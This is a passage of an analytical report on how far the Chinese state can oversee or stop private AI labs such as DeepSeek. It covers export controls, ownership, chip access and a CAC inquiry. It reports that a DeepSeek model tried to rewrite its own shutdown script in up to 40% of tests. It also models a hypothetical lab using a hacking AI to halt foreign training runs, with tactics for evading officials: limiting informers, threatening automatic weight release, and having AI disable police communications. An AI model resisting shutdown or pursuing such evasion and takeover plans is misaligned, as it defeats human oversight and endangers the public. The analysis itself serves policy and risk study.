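The Ministry of Commerce describes the revision as routine and denies that it targets any country. It defends the AI entries mainly on security grounds. Tools that write malicious code could be used against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and the ministry fears that non-state groups could obtain them. It also wants to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne connects the timing to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose potential for cyberattacks worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. A Chinese lab could therefore plausibly have a model like the one in the Hangzhou scenario.

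The rules also show economic motives. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue can stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies, and complained that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. Economic motives explain the solar entries better than a fear of cyberattacks does. According to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the chairman of one solar manufacturer welcomed the controls because they might shift competition from price to quality.

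Many foreign developers build products on cheap Chinese models that they can download and adapt. ChinaTechNews.com reports concern that the new rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to supply these developers. The Ministry of Commerce says the vast majority of AI technologies will remain freely exportable. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists other activities that could qualify for easier treatment, including joint research with foreign resources, making chips abroad and helping to write international standards.

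The treatment of open releases is hard to reconcile with the security argument. A lab that published a restricted model would get an automatic licence, while one that installed it for a single foreign bank would need an ordinary licence. If officials mainly feared that criminals or terrorists would obtain a dangerous model, they would worry most about publication, which makes it available to everyone. The prohibited list may deal with the worst cases, because an automatic licence presumably cannot cover a technology whose export is banned.

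More likely, officials most want to prevent a foreign company from getting exclusive control of Chinese technology and the team behind it, as Meta did with Manus. An open release does not give any one rival an advantage over China, and it brings Chinese labs users and influence around the world. Officials may regret this policy if an open model proves as dangerous as the tools on their prohibited list.

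### Publishing the strongest weights next week

Suppose the Hangzhou lab wants to publish the weights of its best general-purpose model next Friday. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and the lab has never offered it to the public.

On Monday the lab's lawyers would compare the model with the draft catalogue. Its size puts it on the restricted list. They would also need to check whether the training data included any core data and whether the model could generate malicious code, since either might put it on the prohibited list. The malicious code question is awkward because any model that is good at programming can probably write some. Nobody outside the lab would check the lawyers' answer at this stage.

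The lab would then register with the Ministry of Commerce. The form seems designed for a sale, with a named recipient, a destination and a price, whereas an open release is free to anyone in any country. DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently managed to complete it. While the catalogue is still a draft, its new entries do not require a licence, so the lab could publish once it had registered. After the final version takes effect, the lab would also need an automatic licence, which should take little time if the ministry keeps its promise.

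An ethics review might cause more delay if the project needed one and its leader had not yet applied. The CAC's chatbot filing probably does not have to delay the weights.

None of these steps physically prevents the lab from publishing the weights. At one byte per parameter, they would take up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the lab could upload them to a foreign website in about 32 minutes. A founder could skip the registration and start the upload at once, and officials would have to notice it and cut the connection before it finished.

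After publication, officials could order the lab to take down its own copy and tell Chinese websites to do the same. They could ask the foreign website to remove the files, but it would have no duty to comply, and other people's copies would remain even if it did. The draft catalogue excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, and it does not clearly require that release to have been lawful. The controls might therefore stop applying to the model once the lab had released it, even if the release violated them.

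Publishing without registering probably violates the technology trade rules, so the Ministry of Commerce could still bar the founder and the engineers responsible from leaving China, with no fixed end date. That might deter a founder who wanted to keep doing business, but it would not undo the release of the weights. It would also keep in China the people who know how to train the lab's next model, whose knowledge is harder to copy than the weights.

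## DeepSeek: its founder, state investors, chips and regulators

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, owns most of it and controls nearly all the votes, so he would have the last word inside the company on whether to publish a model's weights. But his control is not enough to let DeepSeek act alone. In 2026 the company took money from state-owned companies, the CAC questioned its staff, and it needed far more computing power than Liang could pay for.

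### From a hedge fund's lab to outside investors

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early research. DeepSeek was founded in July 2023, and a partnership called Ningbo Chengen became its investor that August, according to Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025). Liang held the majority of that partnership. The group also had its own cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which its engineers described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). For almost three years, DeepSeek had its own chips and no outside investors, so it did not have to explain its training runs to anyone.

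In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth about 51 billion yuan (some $7.4 billion). Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, puts the company's valuation at more than $50 billion, the highest of any Chinese AI start-up. Liang personally supplied about 20 billion yuan. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Because Liang provided about two-fifths of the money himself, he gave up much less of the company than the size of the round suggests. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that he repeatedly told investors the goal was still artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

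DeepSeek started a second funding round in July, then suspended it after remarks attributed to Liang about Nvidia's chips, and about how China's AI compared with America's, spread online. Liang was reportedly annoyed that someone had repeated them, and the company told some investors verbally that the deal was on hold. China Money Network (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, notes that Bloomberg had not confirmed that the remarks were genuine. Nobody has reported that officials asked for the pause, but they might well have disliked the remarks, and after Jack Ma's speech a founder would have reason to go quiet without being told.

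The pause did not hurt DeepSeek commercially. The company had first aimed to raise 50 billion yuan, then doubled its target, and closed the round in October with 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The round valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan (roughly $92 billion).

### Five per cent and hardly any votes

The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the second round brought in some of China's "most powerful state-backed institutions". State investors supplied 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's figures.

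Almost all the investors bought in through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which now holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. In such a partnership, the limited partners put in money and the managing partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the shares. Liang owns 99% of the managing partner, a small company called Hangzhou Chengce. Hangzhou Chengce contributed 0.0001% of the partnership's capital, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The first-round investors hold their shares through a similar partnership with the same managing partner.

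杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each partner's percentage. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653% of the partnership, so the whole partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion. That makes it possible to estimate what each state-linked investor paid and how much of DeepSeek it indirectly owns:

| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate investment (yuan) | Approximate interest in DeepSeek |
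|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 billion | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles of CICC, an investment bank | 1.91% | 2.0 billion | 0.33% |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chip manufacturer | 1.60% | 1.7 billion | 0.28% |
| National AI fund | None (holds shares directly) | 1.0 billion | 0.16% |

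These investments total 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round, which matches The Information's figure. Together with the national AI fund's purchase in June, they give state-linked investors about 5% of DeepSeek. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the private funds on the list probably manage state money too.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the state set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, is the exception to the partnership arrangement. After the first round, it appeared in DeepSeek's own shareholder register with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). It probably bought more shares directly in October. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan, but the partnership accounts for only 3.439 million. The remaining 32,000 yuan is 0.16% of the company, which would cost 1 billion yuan at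 October's valuation, the same amount the fund reportedly invested. That would bring the fund's stake to about 0.4%, allowing for the dilution of its first stake.

郑 reports that the national AI fund's first-round investment is the only outside money in either round that carries votes. The fund's 0.4% of the vote cannot change any decision. As a direct shareholder, however, it has some access to information, because Article 57 of the Company Law lets shareholders in a limited company read the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports. The fund could therefore read a board resolution to spend several billion yuan on chips, though the resolution need not give the purpose of a training run. None of the reports on the two rounds mentions a director or a veto for the fund, so its stake does not look like a special management share. The state has stronger formal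 rights at Weibo, where it owns 1% of the operating company, than at DeepSeek, where its stake is five times as large.

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports an estimate that Liang owns about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. This is just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese law requires to change a company's charter. If the estimate covers only Liang's own economic interest, Liang controls about 85% or more of the votes, including those of the second-round partnership.

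DeepSeek had the upper hand in the negotiations. It vetted the people behind each fund and turned down at least one whom several funds had wanted to bring in. It told most investors who asked for better terms that there was nothing to discuss, and gave them little information about the company. According to 杨, one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through this kind of structure. If DeepSeek had feared state investors, it would probably have changed the structure to let that one in.

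DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's technology board will make Liang more dependent on officials in another way. The company has hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, and reportedly plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Regulators could halt the sale as late as they halted Ant's, and the investors who have just paid 105.5 billion yuan will want Liang to avoid giving regulators a reason to do so.

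### Who decides which chips a lab can use

DeepSeek's investors may have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. China Mobile and China Telecom own large data centres, and SMIC makes advanced chips. DeepSeek could outvote all three at any shareholder meeting, but it may need their help to train its next model.

The Financial Times' *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025) reported that after DeepSeek became famous, the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but had persistent technical problems, and it could not complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model.

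Chinese officials have also controlled purchases from Nvidia. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, Reuters' sources said that Beijing had approved purchases of the more powerful H200 by DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, on conditions that the NDRC was still working out. A private lab therefore needed permission from both the Chinese and US governments to buy the best chips legally available to it.

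Chinese labs could get around both by renting chips abroad. A lab in Hangzhou could, for instance, send its training job to a data centre in Malaysia and use Nvidia chips that never entered China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

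The American rule probably strengthens the Chinese state's hold on private labs, though the US government presumably wanted the opposite. Labs that cannot rent computing power abroad have to find it at home, where they can buy Nvidia chips if officials agree, or compete for Huawei chips, which are scarce because few Chinese factories can make them. This scarcity lets officials hold a lab back without a formal ban. They can suggest to Huawei or a state-owned data centre that another customer should come first, which leaves the lab with no decision to appeal. Officials have the means to do this to DeepSeek, but no source shows that they have.

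Chips a lab already owns are harder to control than new purchases. Officials can't withdraw permission for a purchase DeepSeek made years ago, so they would have to seize the machines or cut off the electricity. How much this matters depends on how many chips it would take to train a model that gave a firm a decisive lead. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of the model that made it famous, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If a new method could produce a decisive lead with that many chips, officials couldn't prevent it by controlling new purchases.

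DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that it expects to need far more chips. According to 智东西's summary, it doubled the size of its October funding round because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising and because it wanted money in hand if the AI boom ended. It is also getting better at using Chinese hardware. On December 2, 2026, Yicai reported that 14 stocks associated with Huawei's Ascend chips had risen by the daily limit after DeepSeek showed its results on domestic hardware in an open release. If those results hold up for training as well as for inference, DeepSeek will depend less on Washington and more on whoever allocates Huawei's chips.

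### The inquiry that Anthropic's report set off

The CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot shows how much officials knew about the labs they regulate. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, published a 154-page report on misuse of its products. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. It alleged that they relayed their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers.

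If Anthropic is right, the owner of a Chinese chatbot might have sent users' full requests to Claude, shown them the replies and kept copies of those replies for training. Any private data in the requests, such as a client's tax records, would then be on an American company's servers. Anthropic regarded this as theft of its model's abilities, while the CAC was more concerned that Chinese users' data had gone to the United States.

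Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, gives Anthropic's figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | Not given |
| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | Not given |

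DeepSeek's total comes to an average of about ten exchanges a second over two weeks. Anthropic also counted 5,380 fraudulent accounts that sent almost 300,000 of Moonshot's requests in one ten-day period.

The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites sources who said the CAC had summoned all seven companies by September 22 and had questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The CAC focused on those two because of the examples in Anthropic's report, although Alibaba's alleged campaign was more than six times as large as Moonshot's. It had not yet decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

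The CAC acted quickly once a report by Anthropic, a foreign company, gave it a reason, calling in seven of the country's main AI developers within twelve days. Anthropic said the misuse went back to December 2025, nine months before the report, and nothing suggests that Chinese regulators had noticed it in that time, although they have the power to inspect public chatbots. The Ministry of State Security may have known and said nothing, but then it is odd that the CAC followed Anthropic's examples so closely.

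Part of the explanation may be that the CAC came late to AI. When the government began carrying out its 2017 national AI plan, the science ministry was in charge and the CAC had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The CAC's experience is in policing content and data, so it knows how to look for a leak of user data. If it missed one on this scale, it would be unlikely to notice a new ability in a model that no customer had used.

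A lab could keep an internal model secret even more easily than this comparison suggests. Anthropic could detect the traffic because it arrived at Anthropic's own servers, but a model that runs only in a lab's own data centre sends nothing to a foreign company, so no outsider could publish a report about it.

### When DeepSeek would keep a model back

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, a 12-page account of how it decides what to release. DeepSeek had always described itself as committed to openness, and in a statement on its models and training methods it calls itself a research team "adhering to an open-source approach". The policy keeps that commitment but allows the company to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models.

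The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), the behaviours DeepSeek counts as loss of control include self-replication, deception, seeking power and building other AI systems.

For each of the four risks, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards bring the danger down to an acceptable level. They then compare the model with two groups of rivals, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that companies offer only through their own servers. The comparison puts the model in one of three levels:

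| Level | Compared with other models | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | After the normal safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | After a "red-line" analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Only if the analysis also shows a documented margin of safety below the red line |

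A red line is a level of danger that the company will not accept. DeepSeek rates each risk separately, so a model could be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. It also approves online services and downloads separately. A model that passes for use on DeepSeek's website may still fail for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test without guardrails matters because people who download the weights do not get the filters on DeepSeek's servers. In an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the company's filters and in 12% with them.

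The scheme's weakness is that L1 and L2 depend on what competitors have done. If another lab publishes a model that is excellent at hacking, the ceiling for L1 rises, and DeepSeek can release a slightly weaker model without a red-line analysis. This is defensible for a single release, since criminals could download the other model anyway. Over several years, though, each lab could use the previous lab's release to justify its own. DeepSeek may be trying to address this by requiring evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

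DeepSeek's own ethics committee makes the decisions. It has at least seven members, with a chair and two deputies, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the policy and mentions no official who must approve a release, receive the test results or be told that a model has reached L3.

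The state influenced the policy indirectly. The committee's name closely follows the April 2026 measures on AI ethics review, and China's 2023 general rules on research ethics also require a committee of at least seven. DeepSeek therefore seems to have modelled its committee on official rules and then given it an extra task. Some of the policy's red lines come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Officials may also have made it easier for DeepSeek to publish anything at all. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of such risks and kept it private. Experts attributed this kind of discretion to Beijing's wariness about AI dangers.

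Officials can examine any model that DeepSeek publishes, but the dangerous models they would most want to see may now stay on the company's servers. The policy of withholding them restricts what outsiders can get, and the accounts of it describe no comparable limit on what DeepSeek's own staff may do with a model that has failed the test. Several people on the committee would know about such a model, which makes it harder to keep secret, but Liang could choose all of those people.

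### Does DeepSeek serve the state?

American officials have made the strongest accusations. In June 2025, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official also said that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official added that the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and the defence industry.

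The procurement records are weak evidence that DeepSeek willingly supports the military. Anyone can download its models, so an army unit could buy a server with one installed without the company knowing. To show willing support, the records would have to name DeepSeek as the supplier or describe work by its engineers. The official did not publish evidence for the other claims. The allegation about user data is plausible even if DeepSeek is unwilling to share the data, because the security statutes would let officers demand it.

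Other governments have restricted DeepSeek on evidence short of proof. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. These decisions make sense as precautions about where data goes, whether or not Liang takes orders. As of June 2026, the US government had delayed putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist. The delay might reflect doubts about the evidence, but trade negotiations could equally explain it.

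The usual arguments for DeepSeek's independence, its open releases and Liang's votes, are also weaker than they seem. The company chose to make open releases before any official policy required or rewarded them. But they also suit the state, as their lenient treatment in the October export rules suggests, so they don't show whether DeepSeek could act against the government's wishes. Liang's votes protect him against Tencent and China Mobile, but officials who wanted to stop a project would use travel approvals, chip permits or the police, which don't require shareholder approval.

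The attempt to train on Huawei's chips is more revealing, because the company's interests differed from the officials' wishes. DeepSeek went along with the officials and spent months on processors that did not work well enough, which the Financial Times reported delayed its next model. When the attempt failed, it went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and no one appears to have punished it. Liang apparently had room to say that something could not be done, but that is less freedom than being able to refuse.

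## Whether a Chinese lab could act without the state's consent

DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia's chips after failing to train a model on Huawei's, but no public case shows a Chinese AI company refusing an order that it was able to carry out. The known cases differ in what officials knew, what they could make a firm do and how late they acted:

| Case | What officials could learn | What they forbade | What they ordered or urged | Whom they replaced | When they acted |
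|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020–2023 | Its listing plan, which needed an exchange's approval | The listing | A restructuring under financial supervision | Ma, who gave up control without a published order | Two days before trading |
| Didi, 2021–2022 | Its listing plan, and data violations going back six years | New users and app downloads | Delisting from New York | Nobody, as far as is known | Two days after trading began |
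| Manus, 2025–2026 | Its move abroad and its sale, both public | Meta's ownership | Reversal of the sale | Meta, as owner | 119 days after the announcement |
| Weibo, since 2020 | Whatever reaches the licence holder's board | Certain content and financing, by veto | Nothing known | One of three directors | Before any dispute |
| DeepSeek's chips, 2025 | Whatever Huawei's engineers passed on | Nothing known | Use of Huawei's chips | Nobody | Before training |
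| AI specialists' travel, 2026 | Where they want to go | Trips without approval | Nothing known | Nobody | Before departure |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot, 2026 | Alleged data leaks, from Anthropic's report | Nothing yet | Answers from staff | Nobody | Nine months after the alleged leaks began |

Officials' power to stop and punish firms is well documented. They halted a listing, froze an app's growth and undid a sale that had already closed, and all three companies obeyed. Officials also fined Alibaba, Didi and Ant about 33.4 billion yuan in total.

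There is much less evidence that officials notice things early. Ant and Didi could not have hidden their listings, because a company has to tell investors what it is selling. Didi's regulators knew about the plan but misjudged it because they thought their warning had worked. In the one case about how labs train their models, the CAC seems to have learned of the problem from a foreign company. Officials do approve travel in advance, but they learn only where an engineer wants to go, not what the engineer has built.

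The evidence that officials can direct research is weaker still. Their push towards Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model and then failed. They did redesign Ant in detail, but that meant rearranging loans, licences and capital, which financial regulators understand. The state has also missed its own targets in technology. The government wanted China to meet 70% of its own semiconductor needs by 2025, but estimates put the figure at 30% in 2024 (Bartley, 2025, *China's AI Development Trajectory*).

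This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public. If security officers had privately persuaded a lab to drop a project, neither side would have announced it. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If officials could keep that quiet for months in a country with a free press, Chinese officials could hide much more. Their talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 covered unreleased models, so they may know of some that the public does not.

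### The Hangzhou lab against the clock

Suppose the Hangzhou lab has finished its model for breaking into computer systems, and the model would need five days to halt every large training run abroad. The lab has not filed the model with the CAC, because the filing rules exempt internal use.

The main danger for a founder acting in secret is that someone who knows the plan will report it. Suppose 30 people know for three months, and each has a 2% chance per month of telling an official. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the 90th power, or about 16%. If only five people know, it rises to 74%. The founder could therefore have the whole staff train what looks like an ordinary coding model and tell only a handful what it is for. A tip could bring the police within hours. Without one, officials would depend on the ethics review, which starts only if the project's leader applies, or on a supplier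 who wondered about the chips, and either could take months to alert anyone.

The attack would not stay secret for long. Foreign companies would see their training runs fail, their governments would look for the source, and some would call Beijing. The founder would then be openly defying the state, whether or not that was the plan.

If the lab openly defied the state, officials' quickest response would be to cut its electricity, and the next quickest would be to detain its founder. Restricting a whole region's network needs the State Council's approval and would probably take longer. Suppose officials identify the lab one day after the first break-in and need another half-day to agree on what to do and reach the building. By then the attack would have run for a day and a half of the five days it needed, and the companies it had not yet reached would be disconnecting their machines. To succeed,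 the lab would need an AI that worked several times faster, or copies already running on servers elsewhere that could finish the attack without help from the lab in Hangzhou.

A founder who wanted to leave China before launching the attack could upload the weights in about half an hour, but getting the staff out would take longer. Senior AI staff need approval to travel, and officials can stop them by not answering the request. An engineer who did get out might still have a spouse and children in Hangzhou. Once the team was abroad, a formal order like the one against Manus would come far too late to stop the attack, which takes five days. However, the team would then be subject to another country's police. Singapore's government, for example, would have no more reason than China's to let a private company attack foreign data centres from its territory, and its police could cut the power just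 as quickly.

Acting with consent would be slower, and the founder would first have to decide whom to ask. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes the NDRC as the coordinator of AI policy and the science ministry as the leadership's adviser on where AI is heading. But the CAC probably offers the most direct route to the top leadership, because Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs the Party commission it serves. If Cai understood the plan, he would more likely have the state take over the model than let a founder use it, and any exit that followed would belong to the state.

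Consent from a junior official who did not understand the plan would be more useful to the founder. For example, an ethics panel might approve the model as a tool for repairing software flaws. That approval would make the project look legitimate to the lab's staff, so they might be less likely to inform on it. But it would not stop the police from acting once the attack started.

### One secret or five obstacles

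To act alone, the lab needs secrecy, loyal staff, chips and money, control of the weights, and freedom to deploy. Suppose each has a 50% chance of holding for as long as the lab needs it. This figure is invented to show how the five chances combine.

Four of the five needs are more likely to be met if the fifth, secrecy, is met, because officials who don't know about the plan have no reason to frighten the staff, hold back chips, copy the weights or cut the network. If each need had a 50% chance and they were all independent, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. In the extreme case, where the other four are met whenever secrecy is, the chance would be 50%. It cannot be higher, because all five cannot be met more often than any one of them.

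A middle case is more realistic. Suppose secrecy has a 50% chance. If it holds, each of the other four needs has a 90% chance, and if it fails, each has a 10% chance. Any one need, taken by itself, still has a 50% chance. Yet all five now hold about 33% of the time, more than ten times as often as in the independent case. The last two rows below keep the 90% figure but take the chance of secrecy from the informer example:

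| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| The needs are independent | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| The others mostly depend on secrecy | 0.5 × 0.9⁴ | 33% |
| The others depend entirely on secrecy | 0.5 | 50% |
| Thirty people know the plan | 0.16 × 0.9⁴ | 11% |
| Five people know the plan | 0.74 × 0.9⁴ | 48% |

Officials would need the same piece of information before using most of the state's instruments of control, so a firm would not necessarily have to beat each one separately.

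The needs can also conflict, which lowers the chance of meeting all five. Secrecy is easier to keep when few people know, but a large training run requires purchasing staff, technicians and suppliers. If the lab could get enough chips only by telling a state-owned data centre what they were for, it could not have both the chips and secrecy, and the chance would be zero.

These figures don't measure the chance of a private exit, because they leave out whether the AI would work as planned and whether any founder would try. A founder with a valuable company and a family in Hangzhou has strong reasons not to try.

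### Reasons to doubt the state's control

Officials may not understand what a lab's model can do. A regulator used to checking what chatbots say about politics could see a model that finds software flaws as just a useful product.

But Sheehan says this weakness is shrinking. Over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have turned their attention to cyberattacks, AI agents and psychological harm. In 2025, two of those bodies published a framework that deals extensively with extreme risks, such as people losing control of AI, and it now guides the writing of new technical standards. Sheehan also lists the Ministry of State Security among the agencies that help test for cyber vulnerabilities. The ministry's specialists would probably recognise what the Hangzhou model is within a day of using it, but the state would find it harder to get them access to a model that the lab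 has shown to nobody.

Even the American government seems to have relied on companies to come forward. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. A lab that intended to use such an ability by itself would not have told them.

Competition between parts of the state might also give a lab room to act on its own. Political scientists have long described China's system as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and local governments pursue their own interests and bargain over how to carry out central policy. Cities compete to offer successful technology companies favourable treatment, which gives large firms bargaining power over their local regulators. Bartley cites research that found local governments putting AI's economic potential ahead of the central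 authorities' security concerns. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

The national agencies compete too. Sheehan was told that in 2024 they argued over which of them should own a new AI safety institute. They settled on an association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC. It is unclear whether the association has any power that its members lacked. The leadership made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy after ChatGPT appeared but never announced this, and outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works. Sheehan warns that parts of this account are informed speculation.

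Bartley thinks the older theory now describes only part of the system. Local governments and firms still have leeway where growth is the main concern, but the Party takes direct control of technologies it considers strategically vital, including AI, advanced computing and semiconductors. On this view, a lab would have the most freedom while officials saw it as a promising local business, and would lose that freedom as they came to see its model as a strategic asset. By the time the lab had anything worth using in a private exit, it would already be a strategic asset.

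Fragmentation can also make it harder for a lab to act alone, because any one of several agencies could stop it. Suppose four agencies each have a 30% chance of noticing the plan. If they watch independently, the chance that at least one notices is 76%. If all four rely on the same reports from the lab, the chance is only 30%. Agencies that distrust each other and gather their own information may therefore be harder to hide from than a well-coordinated state with one source. Hangzhou's city government could not protect the lab from all of them, since local state security officers answer to their ministry.

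Firms also bargain with the state, and they often get much of what they want. The CAC softened its chatbot rules in 2023, and the draft export catalogue of October 2026 left out the limits on foreign access that officials had discussed with AI companies in July. The Carnegie Endowment says that after the crackdown, the Party loosened its control over technology companies until early 2025 to revive the economy. A lab that matters to economic growth has influence during such periods.

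However, in all these cases firms influenced general rules, usually with help from ministries that wanted the same thing. None shows a firm avoiding a direct order by bargaining once senior leaders had decided on it. Bargaining also requires a firm to tell officials what it wants, so a founder could not negotiate for permission to attack foreign data centres while keeping the plan secret.

Chinese inspectors cannot enter data centres abroad. If the lab trained its model in Malaysia, for example, officials in Hangzhou would see neither the chips nor the electricity bill, though they could still question the engineers at home and demand the lab's own network records. Renting abroad would also make the lab more visible to the data centre's owner and to Washington. The owner would know how much computing power the lab was using, and may need a licence to supply it under the American rule of November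 2026.

A founder might gain more from threatening to publish the model's weights than from publishing them, because publication can't be undone and would give up the lab's lead. The founder could arrange for copies to go online automatically if the police entered the building, then tell officials about the arrangement. That would make a raid risky if the model could break into Chinese systems as easily as American ones. The threat might gain the lab a few days while officials argued. But officials would also learn exactly what the lab had, and might decide that publication was less dangerous than leaving the founder in control.

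The hardest objection to answer is that a capable enough AI might disable the police, border officers and regulators the state relies on, since they all depend on computers and telephones. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, but finding them shows that a private lab can gain this kind of ability before anyone outside knows. A Chinese lab that could read officials' messages would know when the police were coming, and might also be able to forge an order telling them to stay away.

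Officials could still act without a network, for example by sending an officer to a substation to cut the power by hand. To counter that, an AI would have to spread to other sites first or confuse the chain of command for five days. The lab would also be attacking its own government, and employees who had accepted a plan to stop a dangerous race abroad might not accept that. A firm with a decisive strategic advantage could still overcome all this, so the state would have to notice the model before it gave the firm that advantage, and there is little evidence that it can.

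### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The United States also has ways to pressure a private lab, and it used several of them against Anthropic in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

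Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on February 24, 2026, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a risk to the military supply chain. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused two days later. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

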